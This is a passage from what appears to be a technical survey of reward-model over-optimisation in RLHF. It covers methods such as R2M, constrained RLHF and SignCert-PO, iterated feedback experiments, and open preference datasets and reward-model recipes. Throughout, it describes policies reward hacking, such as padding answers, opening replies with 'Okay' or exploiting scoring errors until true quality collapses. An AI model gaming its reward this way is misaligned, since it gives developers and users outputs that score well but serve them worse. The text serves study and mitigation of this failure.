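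Another approach separates length from quality inside the reward model. One output learns the part of raters' preferences that follows length, another learns the rest, and the policy trains only on the second. Open recipes often use a simpler correction, a penalty for each character. Both methods target only a fault that developers already know about. Separating out length would not necessarily stop a policy from turning half its answers into lists. Length is also not always the main problem, since correcting for it did not remove the decline in DPO.

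Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model up to date with a changing policy without collecting new judgements. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the answer's text. An added attention layer selects useful information from these states, and its influence on the score grows during training.

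After each policy update, the program scores a group of answers again and treats the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It then trains the reward model's attention layer and output layer on that pair, with an extra term that spreads the scores further apart. The updates take little compute because the rest of the model stays fixed.

R2M improved the final policies in every setting that Huang and colleagues report. With RLOO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.9% to 24.8% for a Qwen policy and from 28.4% to 34.5% for a Llama policy, while the average answer became about 8% shorter. On Reddit summaries with a Pythia policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

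The hidden states contributed to the gain. For the Llama policy, updating only the output layer, without hidden states, gave 31.0%. Replacing the states with random noise gave 25.4%, worse than leaving the reward model unchanged.

The new training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so they add no new information about what people want. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs still rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. This is evidence that the reward model got better at judging answers from a fixed dataset, but it does not show whether the model got better at judging the answers the policy had learned to write.

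R2M's policies moved further from the reference policy and still won more often, and Huang and colleagues conclude from this that R2M resists over-optimisation. The result could reflect either a higher peak in performance or a later one. The trial covered three families of policies, but both dialogue policies were trained with the same Llama-based reward model.

### A restrained optimiser

Developers can also change how they train the policy on the reward model's scores, without changing the reward model. The KL penalty is the standard method, though in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did no better than early stopping. Constrained training limits the reward directly.

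Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied policies trained on several rewards at once. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for using similar words to a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other automatic measures of wording and diversity as a stand-in for the true reward. When they trained the policy to maximise either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point. When they trained on both rewards together, the best combination of reward values differed from the two separate proxy points because the rewards are correlated.

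The method uses the best combination of reward values as its targets. Training continuously adjusts each reward's weight, raising it when the reward is below its target and lowering it when the reward is above. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring every reward to match its target. Another maximises the rewards but penalises any that exceed their targets.

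To find the targets, as with early stopping, developers must measure the true reward, either across several training runs or repeatedly during one. With one reward model, a target only holds the policy near a peak the developer has already found. With several, targets can do better than early stopping, because the rewards stop tracking the true reward at different times and no single stopping point suits them all. Moskovitz and colleagues report improved evaluation scores, but they tested one small model on one dataset and scored its outputs with a combination of automatic measures.

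These targets apply to average reward. A policy that scores 10 on half its answers and 0 on the rest meets a target of 5 as well as one that always scores 5. Capping each answer's score avoids this, and is a simple form of reward shaping (transforming the score before the policy trains on it).

Suppose a developer caps the reward model's score at the level that only 1% of the reference policy's answers exceed, and best-of-n chooses at random among answers at the cap. As n grows, the true reward approaches the average for that top 1%. The KL divergence from the reference policy never exceeds log 100, or 4.6 nats, for any n. A cap therefore removes the incentive to find the very large reward-model errors that lead to over-optimisation in theory when errors are heavy-tailed. But capped scores cannot separate good answers from bad ones above the cap, and the developer needs another judge to decide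 where to set it.

Ono and colleagues restrain the optimiser differently with SignCert-PO, which works with a variant of GRPO. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the group sampled with it. Training makes the answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

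SignCert-PO estimates how easily each sign could change. It calculates the smallest change in the reward model's output weights that would reverse the sign:

Δ = |advantage| / distance between the answer's hidden state and the group's average.

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. If two answers each have an advantage of 0.5, and their hidden states lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the average, their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training reinforces the first answer less strongly and suppresses the second as strongly as it would otherwise have reinforced it.

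The table shows how often each policy beat a human-written reference answer. BSPO regularises the training of the reward model. AdvPO trains against a pessimistic version of the reward, based on uncertainty in the reward model's last layer.

| Task and policy | SFT model | GRPO variant | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
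| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, the ordinary GRPO variant left both policies worse than the SFT model, which counts as reward hacking even under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. SignCert-PO did better than the SFT model in all six settings and had the highest win rate in five. Some of its leads, including those with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policies, are within the variation between random seeds.

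The training curves for the smallest Pythia policy show that SignCert-PO raised the gold reward as well as delaying its decline. Under ordinary training, the gold reward peaked at about 100 nats and then fell. Stopping at that peak would still have given a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO had at the end of training. SignCert-PO also kept the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers at about 60%, while under ordinary training it fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing.

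SignCert-PO did not remove the need for a KL penalty. When the penalty coefficient was 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The method's advantage was largest with the smallest preference dataset, about 116,000 pairs, and narrowed as the dataset grew.

The trial was broader than most, with two tasks, two model families and two judges. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger ones, so the results do not show whether both judges would rank the methods the same way. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the judge's win rate. Developers without such a judge would have to choose ε another way, and might see smaller gains.

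SignCert-PO also shares a weakness with ensembles. If the reward model strongly and consistently favours long answers, a small change in its output weights will not reverse the sign of their advantage, so the method will treat that error as reliable.

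## Experiments with repeated rounds of feedback and training

If every reward model trained on a set of preference pairs makes the same mistake, new feedback may be the only way to correct it. For example, once a policy starts padding its answers, raters can compare padded answers with concise ones, and a reward model retrained on their choices should stop rewarding the padding. But the retrained model will have other errors, so it is unclear whether new feedback prevents over-optimisation or only delays it.

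### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. In that formula, a policy at distance d from the initial policy (the square root of the KL divergence) has a gold score of d(α − β log d). Suppose training covers the distance in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round then gains

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)),

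and the k gains add up to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the same distance into k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. With the invented values used earlier, α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the gold score for a single round peaks at 1.11, when d is about 7.4. Splitting that distance into four rounds adds 0.15 × 7.4 × log 4, or about 1.54, for a total of 2.64. The peak for four rounds is four times as high and occurs at four times the distance because, under the formula, each round is a new run with the same potential gain.

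The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same, so the fourth round offers as much improvement as the first. It also assumes that distances add up, so four rounds of 1.85 each leave the policy 7.4 from where it began. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how divergence grows within a single run, and did not test either assumption across rounds. They also warned that the result can hold only up to some maximum k. Without that limit, it would imply unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds, because the original formula has an infinite slope at d = 0.

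### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with small open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter proxies, with prompts from AlpacaFarm, and repeated some tests with 160-million-parameter proxies. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. They trained a new proxy on these choices, then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

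The KL penalty was very weak. With a coefficient of 0.0001, it subtracted only 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 200 nats, so it did little to prevent over-optimisation in any round.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. Later proxies tracked the gold model more closely, and the policies reached higher gold scores at the same divergence. The best results came from pooling the preference data from all rounds and restarting the policy from the SFT model each time. For most methods, the gains flattened after about three rounds. A small gap between proxy and gold scores remained with every method after the fourth round, and the mismatch between the full score distributions grew again at high divergence.

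Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the preference data: keeping only the newest 1,000 comparisons, drawing a constant-size sample from all rounds, and pooling everything. Pooling was clearly best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling was slightly better than using only the newest data, and ensuring that the sample included every prompt exactly once made little difference.

Pooling gives the fourth proxy 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of its advantage may come from having more data rather than from using answers written by newer policies. A control with 4,000 comparisons of the SFT model's answers would have separated the two effects. But the proxy trained only on the newest data had no more comparisons than the first-round proxy, and it still prevented the collapse at high divergence. This is good evidence that fresh answers themselves help, though that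 setting had only four seeds.

The team also tried combining the proxies from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter proxies, none of these methods did much better than using the latest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest had come close to the results of pooling by round four. Unlike the members of the ensembles in earlier trials, these proxies were trained on answers from different policies, so the older ones had never been trained on the kind of answer that the current policy writes.

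### Restarting or continuing the policy

The third choice was where the policy starts each round. Restarting from the SFT model discards both the improvements and the bad habits from the previous round, while continuing from the latest policy keeps both. Wolf and colleagues also tested a compromise that mixes the previous round's starting and final weights:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous end.

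Setting η to 0 always restarts from the SFT model, and setting it to 1 continues from the latest policy.

Continuing to train the same policy gave the worst results. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model, with data sampled the same way, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to long training making the policy's answers less varied, which leaves PPO with few alternatives to reinforce. The compromise improved steadily on average and worked better with larger proxies, but it could not recover the seeds that had over-optimised most severely.

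These results do not fit either assumption behind the k-round formula. The gains shrank from round to round, and the best method reset the policy to its starting point each round, so distances did not accumulate. The formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, and that approach failed in these experiments.

The failure may have more to do with continuing from a damaged policy than with continuing in general. Every round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty, so policies often went well past their peak before the next round began. A developer who stopped near the peak would start the next round from a less damaged policy, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for methods that do not restart. This matters for the open recipe by Dong and colleagues, which continues from its last checkpoint.

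Restarting the policy also carries a risk, because a reward model that has adapted to one policy may not be able to train another from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2023 study by McKinney and colleagues in which rewards learned online failed in this way. The 2025 paper's repaired rewards could train new policies in three simulated control tasks, but performance in the glucose monitoring task got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Pooling may reduce this risk for language models, because the pooled data includes answers from each stage that a restarted policy is likely to pass through.

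The small models are a reasonable guide to whether fresh judgements help, but a poor guide to which method is best. Wolf and colleagues justify using a small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affects the peak, but that finding covers only two policy sizes. Proxy size is a bigger concern, because going from 70 to 160 million parameters brought two weaker methods close to the best one, and proxies with billions of parameters could change the ranking again. The first round also had only 1,000 comparisons, half the number that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do noticeably better than chance, which left unusually large room for improvement. Computing time limited the scale, as each seed took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU for four rounds, plus 18 hours to score the answers with the gold model.

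### Continuing with larger models

In a much larger experiment, continuing worked well. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on up to 200,000 choices from a simulated judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared three schedules:

- Offline: collect all choices on the SFT model's answers, then train one reward model and one policy.
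- Periodic: after every 25,600 choices, retrain the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far.
- Online: after every 64 choices, make a small update to the existing reward model and policy.

The periodic schedule is close to the method that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, which was to pool the data and restart training. The periodic and online schedules both did much better than offline training. The periodic schedule improves as the periods get shorter, but each restart repeats the training, so shorter periods require more of it. Online updates avoid this repetition. When Asghari and colleagues also selected the pairs of answers on which the reward model was least certain, they needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result of offline training with 200,000.

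Online training had a problem too, because performance eventually collapsed with earlier algorithms. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by changing the policy update. If the reward model gives an answer a probability p of beating its rival, the training signal is p − ½ for that answer and ½ − p for the rival. The new rule adds a small positive constant to both signals. With p = 0.7 and a constant of 0.05, for example, the signals change from +0.20 and −0.20 to +0.25 and −0.15. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse, but produced worse policies.

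Outdated rewards were probably not the only cause of the collapse, since changing the policy update was enough to prevent it and the reward model was learning from new choices throughout. Unstable training may also explain some of the decline in Wolf and colleagues' continued policies. The two experiments differ in many ways, including model size, amount of data and frequency of updates, so we cannot tell from them which difference made continuing work.

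Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, continued training the policy without collecting new judgements. After each stage of PPO, they retrained the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose answers had become more likely under the current policy. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate measured with a gold model was 62.9% for ordinary PPO, 71.4% with two stages and 73.6% with three.

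A separate test with one random seed shows where the improvement came from:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value function and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference produced most of the gain over two stages. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so the reweighting was extremely mild. Even if the two answers in a pair had together become e⁵⁰ times more likely, the pair's weight would be at most about 1.05. Multi-round training can therefore improve a policy partly by letting it move further from the SFT model, even if the reward model hardly changes. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty alone also helped, but less than the full method did.

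*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared repeated rounds of DPO that updated only the reference policy with rounds that also improved the answers in the dataset. Updating only the reference policy produced lower win rates on unfamiliar prompts.

### Old exploits and new ones

Mathematics is a clear test of updating the reward model during training because the answers can be checked. *Cooper* (2025) first trained a policy against a fixed reward model. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark reached about 58%, then fell below 52% around step 120 as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Updating prevented the collapse, but stopping the fixed-model run at its peak would have given nearly the same accuracy.

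Retraining a reward model once on its known faults may not help for long. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write replies as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising during training, but performance on MindEval, a separate counselling benchmark, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

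The team identified 20 such habits and built about 15,000 new training pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of them. They trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 pairs. A policy trained against it still improved on MindEval and then declined, and it mostly exploited different habits. The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the original, so the problem was not visible in an ordinary accuracy test.

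This is strong evidence that, at least in this task, fixing known faults can delay over-optimisation but not prevent it. It is weaker evidence against fresh human feedback, because people judging the policy's new answers might have noticed faults that were not on the list. The preferred answers in the new pairs were ones that the original reward model scored highly, so unlisted faults could survive or even grow stronger.

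Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, another language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could add a penalty for one of them. The MindEval score then peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, so this method both raised the peak and reduced the decline. Scores improved on every part of the benchmark, most of all on the part that penalises repetitive and formulaic replies, which are close to what the added penalties target. Searching for faults before policy training can also help. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model on bad answers it had overrated, and policies could then train for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

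Updating the judge can also make things worse if no outside information corrects it. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own judgements of its answers, after reversing some of its judgements on safety questions so that only 72.1% agreed with GPT-5's. Between the first update and the third round, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 percentage points when the judge was updated with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when the judge stayed fixed. A policy and judge that share weights can therefore amplify an error over several rounds. Wang and colleagues describe a more general form of this risk, in which a policy and its judge adapt to each other and settle into a new form of reward hacking.

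The experiments suggest that fresh judgements can raise the true reward a policy reaches, as well as postpone its decline. But each new reward model is still reliable for only a limited amount of optimisation, and a policy that trains against it for long enough may exploit it too.

### Conservative offline training before online training

Many developers train offline with DPO before they begin online training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a high β in DPO makes later online training less safe, even though it keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

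One experiment used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained with DPO at three values of β. Each version was then trained online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the true reward was the accuracy of the final answers. To measure damage, each reward was divided by the magnitude of its starting value, the true reward was subtracted from the proxy, and the positive gaps were added up over training. The damage was 31.1 at β = 0.310, 43.0 at β = 1.000 and 145.8 at β = 2.379.

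The evidence for a general effect is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report one result for each β and no repeated runs, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap was also negative for most of the training, which over-optimisation would not produce, and the damage measure ignores negative values. With the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting reward that was close to zero.

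Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, and that the policy then finds the reward model's errors faster. But the measured entropy, a standard measure of variety, was almost the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's own proof also contradicts the explanation, because it shows that entropy rises with β.

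The online stage also differed between the three policies, because its KL penalty increased with β. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given divergence, so the online penalty could explain some of the difference. Testing the claim would require several runs at each β with the same online penalty, and a direct comparison of how accuracy changes during training.

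## Open recipes: preference data and reward models

Each round of online training produces new answers that need judging. Large laboratories can pay people to do this, but a team without paid annotators needs an automatic judge that it can afford to run on hundreds of thousands of answers. In 2024 Dong and colleagues built one from public data and published the datasets, code, settings and models. Their scores are now out of date, because much better judges are free to download, but their procedure is still a useful guide to what such a team needs: preference pairs already labelled by others, a starting checkpoint, a training method, and tests of the result.

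### Public preference data

Dong and colleagues considered two mixtures of datasets. The smaller one, mix1, combines HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons. The larger one, mix2, leaves out the summaries and contains the ten datasets below. Lengths are average tokens per answer.

| Dataset | Content | Labels from | Pairs | Preferred length | Rejected length |
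|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Chats with an early Claude model | People | 115,396 | 82 | 74 |
| SHP | Reddit comments | Reddit users | 93,301 | 174 | 89 |
| HelpSteer | General prompts | People | 37,131 | 116 | 89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety questions | People | 26,874 | 70 | 75 |
| UltraFeedback | General prompts | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 280 | 211 |
| UltraInteract | Multi-step reasoning | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 397 | 417 |
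| CodeUltraFeedback | Programming | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 | 428 | 401 |
| Argilla-Math | Mathematics | GPT-4 | 2,418 | 277 | 265 |
| OpenOrca | General instructions | GPT-4 | 6,926 | 165 | 261 |
| Capybara | Multi-turn dialogue | GPT-4 | 14,811 | 348 | 402 |

Mix2 contains about 849,000 pairs. OpenAI's models labelled 68% of them, and UltraFeedback supplies 40%. A judge trained on mix2 therefore learns GPT-4's preferences more than people's.

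Even human labels mean different things in different datasets. In HH-RLHF, people compared two replies to the same conversation. In SHP, the preferred comment is the one that got more approval on Reddit, where a joke or an early posting time may also have helped. HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, and the preference pairs come from comparing those ratings.

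Dong and colleagues removed about 10% of the data during cleaning. They deleted conversations with empty turns, pairs whose label contradicted other fields, and meaningless samples. Where a dataset gave numerical scores, they also dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, because the labels on such pairs are often wrong. From SHP they kept only pairs in which one comment's score was more than twice the other's, with at most five pairs per post. Dropping close pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves few training examples of the fine distinctions the judge must make between several answers from one policy.

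### Training the scalar reward model

Dong and colleagues started the reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of Llama 3, because the SFT model of their own that they would normally have used was not ready yet. They replaced the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a scalar head that outputs a single number, like the one Stiennon and colleagues had used. They then trained the whole network, including the new layer, with the Bradley-Terry loss.

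Training makes one pass through the data with 512 pairs per update, or about 1,660 updates for mix2. The learning rate rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 3% of updates (roughly 50), then declines along a cosine curve.

UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which form up to six pairs, so each answer can appear up to three times in one pass over the data. Further passes would mainly lead the model to memorise the data, and Gao and colleagues found no benefit from repeating a small dataset.

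Settings have changed little since then. *RRC* (2026), a study of reward design, trained its reward models for one epoch with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 256 pairs per update. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10,240 pairs per update on a dataset of 26 million pairs. Increasing the batch size from the 256 pairs used in development reduced computation by about 35% without changing the final performance. One pass takes about 2,500 updates but requires 64 H800 GPUs.

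A more substantive change is to weight each pair by the strength of the preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* multiplies a pair's loss by how much better the annotators thought the preferred answer was, so a clear preference counts for more than a slight one.

### Training the pairwise preference model

Dong and colleagues also trained a model that reads both responses together and picks one. They write each pair as an instruction containing the prompt, response A and response B, then fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict the letter of the preferred response. The training works like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the network needs no new layer.

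The program randomly chooses which answer comes first. If the preferred answer always came first, the model could learn to reply "A" regardless of the answers' content. Random ordering removes the overall advantage of always choosing the first answer, but the model may still change its choice on a particular pair when the answers swap places. A user can guard against this by averaging the results from both orders, which doubles the computation.

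To get a probability, the program looks at how likely the model is to write each letter:

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

If the letter A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.2, the result is 75%. Training again runs for one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Short samples share blocks of 3,072 tokens, and each update uses 128 blocks.

The scalar model needs fewer evaluations to rank many answers. For eight answers it needs eight, while comparing every pair takes 28. Developers can also subtract a length penalty more easily from a score than from a pairwise verdict. Dong and colleagues chose the scalar model for policy training for these reasons, even though the pairwise model was more accurate.

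Generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it, have since become the more accurate option. Among models trained on the data from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best generative one scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and the best scalar one 82.4%. But a generative judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar one, which makes it impractical for most online training. The generative method also worked only when training started from a reasoning model, and failed with an ordinary instruction-following model.

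### What the RewardBench results showed

Dong and colleagues tested their judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is supposed to be clearly better. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge ranked correctly.

| Base model | Method | Data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prompting only | None | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
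| Llama-2-13B | Scalar | mix1 | 96.4 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Scalar | mix2 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pairwise | mix2 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

Accuracy was 33 points higher with mix2 than with mix1 in safety and 24 points higher in reasoning, the areas where mix2 adds the most data. But the base model also changed, because the mix1 result comes from UltraRM-13B, an existing reward model built on the older Llama 2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already beat UltraRM-13B by 16 points in safety and 11 in reasoning before it had any preference training. The newer base could therefore account for about half of each gain, though this estimate is rough because prompting a model is very different from training a scalar head.

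The last two rows allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model and a dataset. The pairwise format cut the error rate in reasoning from 13.6% to 5.3% and changed the other categories by less than two points. Reading two solutions side by side may make it easier to find the step where one goes wrong.

It may also make a superficial clue easier to use. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the correct solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it under a heading. GPT-4 also decided which answer was correct for some of the Chat-Hard pairs, which favours judges that learned from GPT-4's labels. Most of mix2 comes from GPT-4, so that column probably overstates how good the two judges trained on mix2 are.

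### The length test

To measure length bias, Dong and colleagues sampled several answers to each of 2,000 prompts from their SFT model (eight per prompt according to the paper's text, 16 according to a caption). For each prompt, they calculated the correlation between answer length and score. The average correlation was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for their own scalar model.

With so few answers, the correlation for any one prompt is very noisy. But the average over 2,000 prompts has a standard error of less than 0.01, so even 0.06 is a real tendency. Some longer answers are better, so the tendency is not necessarily an error. Both values are small, with length explaining less than 4% of the variation in scores for a typical prompt. A policy in training can still exploit a weak tendency by making every answer longer.

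Dong and colleagues suggest that part of the improvement comes from UltraInteract, OpenOrca and Capybara, in which the preferred answers are shorter on average. The lengths in the first table support this. The preferred answer is on average 59 tokens longer across the three mix1 datasets with available lengths, and 35 tokens longer across mix2. UltraInteract accounts for most of this drop because it is much larger than the other two. But the base models also differ, so the data may not be the only cause.

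*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which balancing lengths in the data weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

Some newer reward models have overcorrected for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on school mathematics. They had a language model expand a correct solution from about 170 words to about 480 while keeping it correct, then compared each version with an incorrect solution. An older model ranked the correct solution higher far more often when it was long. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to reduce length bias, did so more often when it was short, and sometimes ranked a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. A near-zero correlation between length and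 reward on ordinary answers would not rule out either fault.

### Newer preference datasets

Since 2024, developers have put more effort into checking labels than into collecting larger numbers of them. The table compares the main public datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Labels from | Quality control | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 9,125 | People | 3–5 annotators per pair | Permitted |
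| Skywork-Preference v0.2 (2024) | 80,000 | People and language models | Selection from existing datasets | Some limits |
| INF-ORM-Preference (2024) | 80,000 | Skywork's labels, with strengths from GPT-4o | As above | Some limits |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | People | 3–5 annotators per pair, with specialists | Permitted (CC-BY-4.0) |
| SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million, of which 26 million passed curation | People and language models | Human checks, then automatic filtering | Depends on the source |

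NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* is the most useful of these to a team that wants human labels with few legal restrictions. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared answers from 17 language models. Those who judged scientific questions had relevant degrees, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. Annotators could search the web but not use language models.

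Annotators compared two answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. NVIDIA removed a pair if any annotator considered both answers invalid. For the rest, it kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Agreement between annotators was then very high (weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the filter had removed much of the disagreement.

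The instructions given to annotators also affect how a reward model scores responses. NVIDIA asked annotators to value comments and good style in code as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the resulting preference pairs scored 54.8% on the coding questions in JudgeBench, little better than guessing, because those questions are graded only on correctness.

Label quality can matter more than dataset size. NVIDIA trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on two datasets and reached 68.6% on JudgeBench with the 9,125 samples of HelpSteer2-Preference, compared with 64.9% with the 80,000 pairs of Skywork-Preference. Liu and colleagues found less of an advantage for human labels when they trained reward models on each public dataset separately. The average over seven benchmarks was 68.2 for the human-labelled HelpSteer3, 68.8 for UltraFeedback and 68.7 for Preference 700K, a collection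 from the RLHF Workflow project. Their reward models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger base model may need fewer examples. Combining all the public datasets gave 68.9, lower than the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 curates its data

Liu and colleagues gathered SynPref-40M from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of its pairs include prompts or answers from language models. Adding 12 million of these pairs unchecked brought almost no improvement, so they developed a two-stage process for deciding which labels to trust.

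The first stage begins with the 80,000 Skywork pairs. People check some of them to create a "gold" set, and language models label others to create a "silver" set. A reward model is then trained on the silver set and tested on the gold set. For every gold pair, the program retrieves similar unchecked pairs, with more of them where the reward model did badly. If p is the probability of winning that the reward model gave the correct answer, the program retrieves eight pairs when p is at most 0.5, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, otherwise. For example, it retrieves one pair when p is 0.9.

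Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompts include similar pairs that people have already judged, so the human labels guide the automatic ones. Eight repetitions of this stage produce about a million pairs.

The second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. If the best reward model so far agrees with a pair's existing label, the pair is not relabelled. Otherwise, language models choose the label. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, provides another consistency check. Human reviewers of a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those that the models had reversed.

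Human guidance made a large difference. By the eighth repetition of the first stage, the average benchmark score was 83.0, against 74.5 for a version that used only language models and the reward model. In a separate test of a single repetition, having language models filter the data without human examples improved the score by only 0.1 points. This is discouraging for a team without annotators, whose cheapest option is to ask a language model to relabel public data.

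Human annotators also needed help to label well. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had web search, language models and guidelines written for each pair.

The project needed little human labelling for its size. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some unpaid authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 100,000 labels. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, they would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 pairs from an early version of the data outperformed the best earlier open model. A smaller project might not get the same result with 290,000 pairs of its own, because those pairs came from the full curation process.

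Users' reactions are another possible source of labels. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on feedback in real conversations, without annotated pairs. These models matched or beat conventional reward models. Only teams that have suitable conversations can use this method.

### Current open reward models

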